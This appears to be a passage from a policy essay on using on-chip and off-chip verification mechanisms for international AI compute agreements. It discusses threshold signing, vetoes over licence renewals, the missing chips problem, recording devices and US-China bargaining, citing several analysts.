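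Aarne and Petrie propose using two security processors, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The mechanism comparing the outputs would need a protective enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc. A country outside both blocs could rely on the result as long as the two blocs did not collude. In their example, using two processors might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

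Either bloc could hide a function that made its processor give a wrong output on command, and the mismatch would lock the owner's device. Using two processors would therefore protect the owner from false reports but give each supplier a possible kill switch. A mismatch could trigger an alarm instead of a lock, which would be enough for an agreement based on reports but too weak for one that relied on the chip to block forbidden work.

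### Who signs the rules, and who keeps the chips running

Clipper split each key between two agents, but both belonged to the US government, so the split did not protect a German buyer from that government. A threshold scheme could share control between states. Each of n parties holds a signing key, and the chip carries out an instruction only if at least k of them have signed it.

To block an instruction, enough parties must refuse that fewer than k are left. That takes n − k + 1 refusals. With 3 of 5, any three parties can approve an instruction and any three can block it. Two refusals are not enough, because the other three can still sign. (Aarne and Petrie put the blocking number at n − k, which is one too few.)

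If China were one of the five signatories and the United States had two close allies among the others, those three could impose a rule that slowed the chips China uses, and China could not stop them. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. Requiring all five signatures would give each state a veto, but a veto could protect a state or threaten it, depending on what happens to the chips when a signatory refuses to sign.

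| Signatures needed, out of 5 | Refusals needed to block | If the vote is on a new rule | If the vote is on renewing licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Any one state can keep the old rules | Any one state can stop the chips |
| 3 | 3 | Three states can bind the other two | Three states can stop the chips |
| 1 | 5 | Any one state can impose a rule on all | The chips stop only if all five refuse |

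A veto over new rules protects a state from having worse terms forced on it, because the old rules stay in force and the chips keep running. But if a state vetoes a licence renewal, the licences run out and the chips stop. If China and the United States each had this second veto, each could shut down the other's data centres by withholding approval. A cautious state would therefore want a high approval threshold for new rules and a low one for renewals.

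Expiring updates blur this distinction, because refusing to sign the next version stops the chips just as refusing a licence would. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the parties extend the current version. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needs a majority and there are three blocs, any two could demand concessions from the third by threatening to withhold it. Aarne and Petrie propose signing devices that number everything they sign, so that nobody could approve two conflicting versions unnoticed, but they leave the details to future research.

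Two other arrangements avoid giving a rival control over renewals. Harack and colleagues point out that the inspected state can run the licensing system itself while its rival watches, so the rival could see a violation but not turn anything off. The agreement could instead require only reports from the chips. Petrie and Aarne explain that chips that only report do not need forced updates, because each report shows which set of rules it refers to.

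Vetoes over rule changes also have drawbacks. Every state would have to agree before the rules could be tightened, so the state most willing to take risks would set the limit for everyone. A state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism could also veto the repair and remain the only one free of the rules. The parties might therefore require fewer signatures for security repairs than for new restrictions, though they would have to agree on which updates counted as repairs. Updates that change who must approve later ones should require every state's signature.

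### Rules that bind the country that makes the chips

Key escrow required foreigners to trust an authority that answered only to Americans. The Chip Security Act would be similarly one-sided, covering exported chips but not those in American data centres. Nuclear agreements usually apply to both sides. MacArthur and colleagues note that a state hosting an inspection will later be the inspector, which discourages it from abusing its position.

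An agreed regime differs from export enforcement in almost every respect.

| | Unilateral export enforcement | Agreed regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The exporting country | The member states together |
| Which chips they cover | Exported ones | Those in every member state, including the chipmaker's |
| Access for inspectors | Whatever buyers and their governments allow | Visits in both directions |
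| Response to a violation | An investigation or loss of supplies | The other members retaliate or stop complying |
| Time needed | Months to a few years | Probably longer, because the states must first negotiate |

Export enforcement needs the cooperation of buyers in places like Singapore and Malaysia, not China's approval. Aarne and Petrie accept that hardware can enforce export controls without winning international trust. A government that only wants to catch smugglers could reasonably skip most of the conditions discussed here. But export enforcement does not let the United States see what China does with chips it makes itself, or let China see what American companies do at home.

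An agreement that binds both sides would need a register of chips, data centres and factories, and random inspections to check it. That would be a heavy demand on the United States, which would have to let foreign or international inspectors into its most valuable data centres. The register would also have to include chips made before the agreement, which lack the new mechanism. Aarne and Petrie think the parties would find most of these through chipmakers' records, and that gaming chips could stay exempt because nobody could easily gather enough of them unnoticed.

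Their most troubling case is what they call the missing chips problem. A government could report some of its chips lost and use them in a secret data centre. If chips do sometimes go missing, the claim is hard to disprove. A mechanism that enforced rules on the chip itself would still restrict the missing chips, but states would have to accept that enforcement.

The parties would also have to want the same rule. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at a large AI conference in Shanghai. Chinese regulators were mainly concerned with information security and content control, so Graylin expects little interest in agreements about AI escaping human control. Joint measures against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks seemed more promising. Chips can count operations, but they often can't show whether a calculation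 serves a defender or an attacker, because that depends on how someone uses the result.

### Something in return

Clipper offered foreign customers little they could not buy elsewhere without escrow. The TPM did better because it came with disk encryption and, eventually, Windows 11. A state that accepts limits on its AI chips would likewise expect a benefit it could not easily get otherwise.

At the Shanghai conference, the most frequent Chinese request was for the United States to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Access to TSMC's factories also came up. The requests came from contacts in industry and policy, so they were not an official offer. They suggest what a bargain might include, such as more chips or manufacturing capacity in exchange for verified reports on their use.

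Washington would have to let a rival gain real computing power. Graylin reports the sceptics' view that taking companies off the lists would transfer capability in return for goodwill. He thinks they are right about Beijing's motives, but still favours a conditional trial with a few companies, because the United States could reverse it. The defence bill's proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would make such bargaining harder by removing one of the most attractive things American negotiators could offer.

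Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. If China opened its data centres in exchange for chips, it could lose the chips after the next US election and could not take back what inspectors had learned. Exchanging small shipments for short periods of reporting would limit what either side could lose at once, but would not remove the problem.

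A state might also join mainly for information about its rival. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model in which two blocs each decide whether to keep an agreement or race ahead. They assume that winning the race is worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and that the first to break the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning. Under these assumptions, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. A government that saw little danger in racing would reach a different conclusion.

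In the model, agreements based on reports also do better than those in which chips enforce the rules. If one side stops reporting, the other can abandon the limits immediately. With enforced rules, a state that had secretly learned to disable the mechanism could gain an advantage while its rival's chips were still restricted.

### Devices outside the chip

Many of these difficulties arise because the mechanism is inside the chip, so Harack and colleagues look for ways to move the checking outside. They think that rules for AI work in data centres are not verifiable today, but could become so after about five years of serious effort. One version of their scheme would work roughly like this:

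1. Inspectors confirm which equipment a data centre contains and how it connects. They return after repairs, at random, and when the rival requests a visit.
2. Recording devices on the network compute hashes of the data that enters and leaves each group of chips, and send only the hashes to the rival.
3. When the rival wants to check some of the work, the owner takes the matching data in encrypted form to a second data centre. This one is on neutral territory, and both sides have inspected it.
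4. Programs that both sides have approved confirm that the data fits the hashes and that the work followed the rules. Only the result leaves the building.

The owner cannot substitute innocent data later, because it would not produce the same hashes. The rival never sees the data itself.

A recording device could use older chips that specialists can inspect, and each side could install its own. A third device from a neutral country would help settle disputes between the two sides. A device that only records cannot stop an AI chip, and the chip's owner can disconnect the device, though the rival would notice.

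| Approach | What the rival can learn | Can it stop the chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip mechanism | Where a chip roughly is, or how much work it did | Possibly, depending on the hardware and firmware | Nobody can fully check a finished leading-edge chip |
| Separate recording devices | Whether the recorded work followed the rules | No, if they only record | Hidden connections, and heavy traffic between chips |
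| Site inspections | What equipment is in the building | No | Millions of chips, and no view of the computing |

The separate devices also have problems. AI chips that work together exchange too much data to record in full, so the devices would have to watch whole groups of chips from outside. Somebody might smuggle in a tiny transmitter or hide secret data in the last digits of ordinary-looking results. Harack and colleagues also leave open whether hardware that both sides trust could keep up with the traffic.

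Separate devices cannot completely replace on-chip functions. A device installed in a data centre cannot find a chip that has left the building, whereas an on-chip location check gives some warning. Harack and colleagues would use the chips' own attestation as a second source of evidence where possible. But if two rivals allow each other's inspectors in, separate devices look easier to accept than a foreign-controlled function in every chip. On-chip checks are more useful for exports to buyers who will not accept regular visits.

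### A state that makes its own chips

A state might still refuse even if all these conditions were met, especially if it could make good chips itself. China is close enough to doing so that this objection is serious. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that Chinese companies still trained their best models largely on foreign hardware through partners abroad. Graylin also cites projections in Congress that China will make a chip equivalent to NVIDIA's H200 in 2028.

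On-chip mechanisms would probably arrive later than that. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if chip companies started today. By then, access to American chips might no longer be enough to persuade China to accept American mechanisms. Location checks in software could come much sooner, but they would not show what Chinese-made chips were doing.

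A state could also join and later withdraw. Aarne and Petrie concede that a country with its own chip industry could do this gradually by making chips without the mechanism. Other countries would have some time to respond, because replacing a large stock of chips takes years. Aarne and Petrie also note that no country yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. This gives the countries in the supply chain some leverage, but a country trying to escape foreign pressure has reason to build the parts of the chain it lacks.

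Recent diplomacy offers only limited encouragement. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chips are also poorly suited to verifying that promise, because a drone's owner could replace a monitored chip when war began, and Harack and colleagues expect governments to resist detailed checks on their weapons.

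The best argument for doing the technical work anyway comes from the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues write that the treaty relied on equipment for checking missiles as they left a Soviet factory, and that work on such methods began years before the signing. Without the equipment, the two governments might have been willing to agree before they could verify compliance. But the example does not show that developing a verification method makes governments willing to use it. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began developing ways to verify weapons plutonium, and the effort ended when politics in both countries changed.

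China might also put governance functions in its own chips. Huawei already sells servers with a controller that can stop the main processor, so Chinese engineers are familiar with strong hardware control. The United States would then have to decide whether to believe reports signed with Chinese keys, from chips it could not fully inspect.
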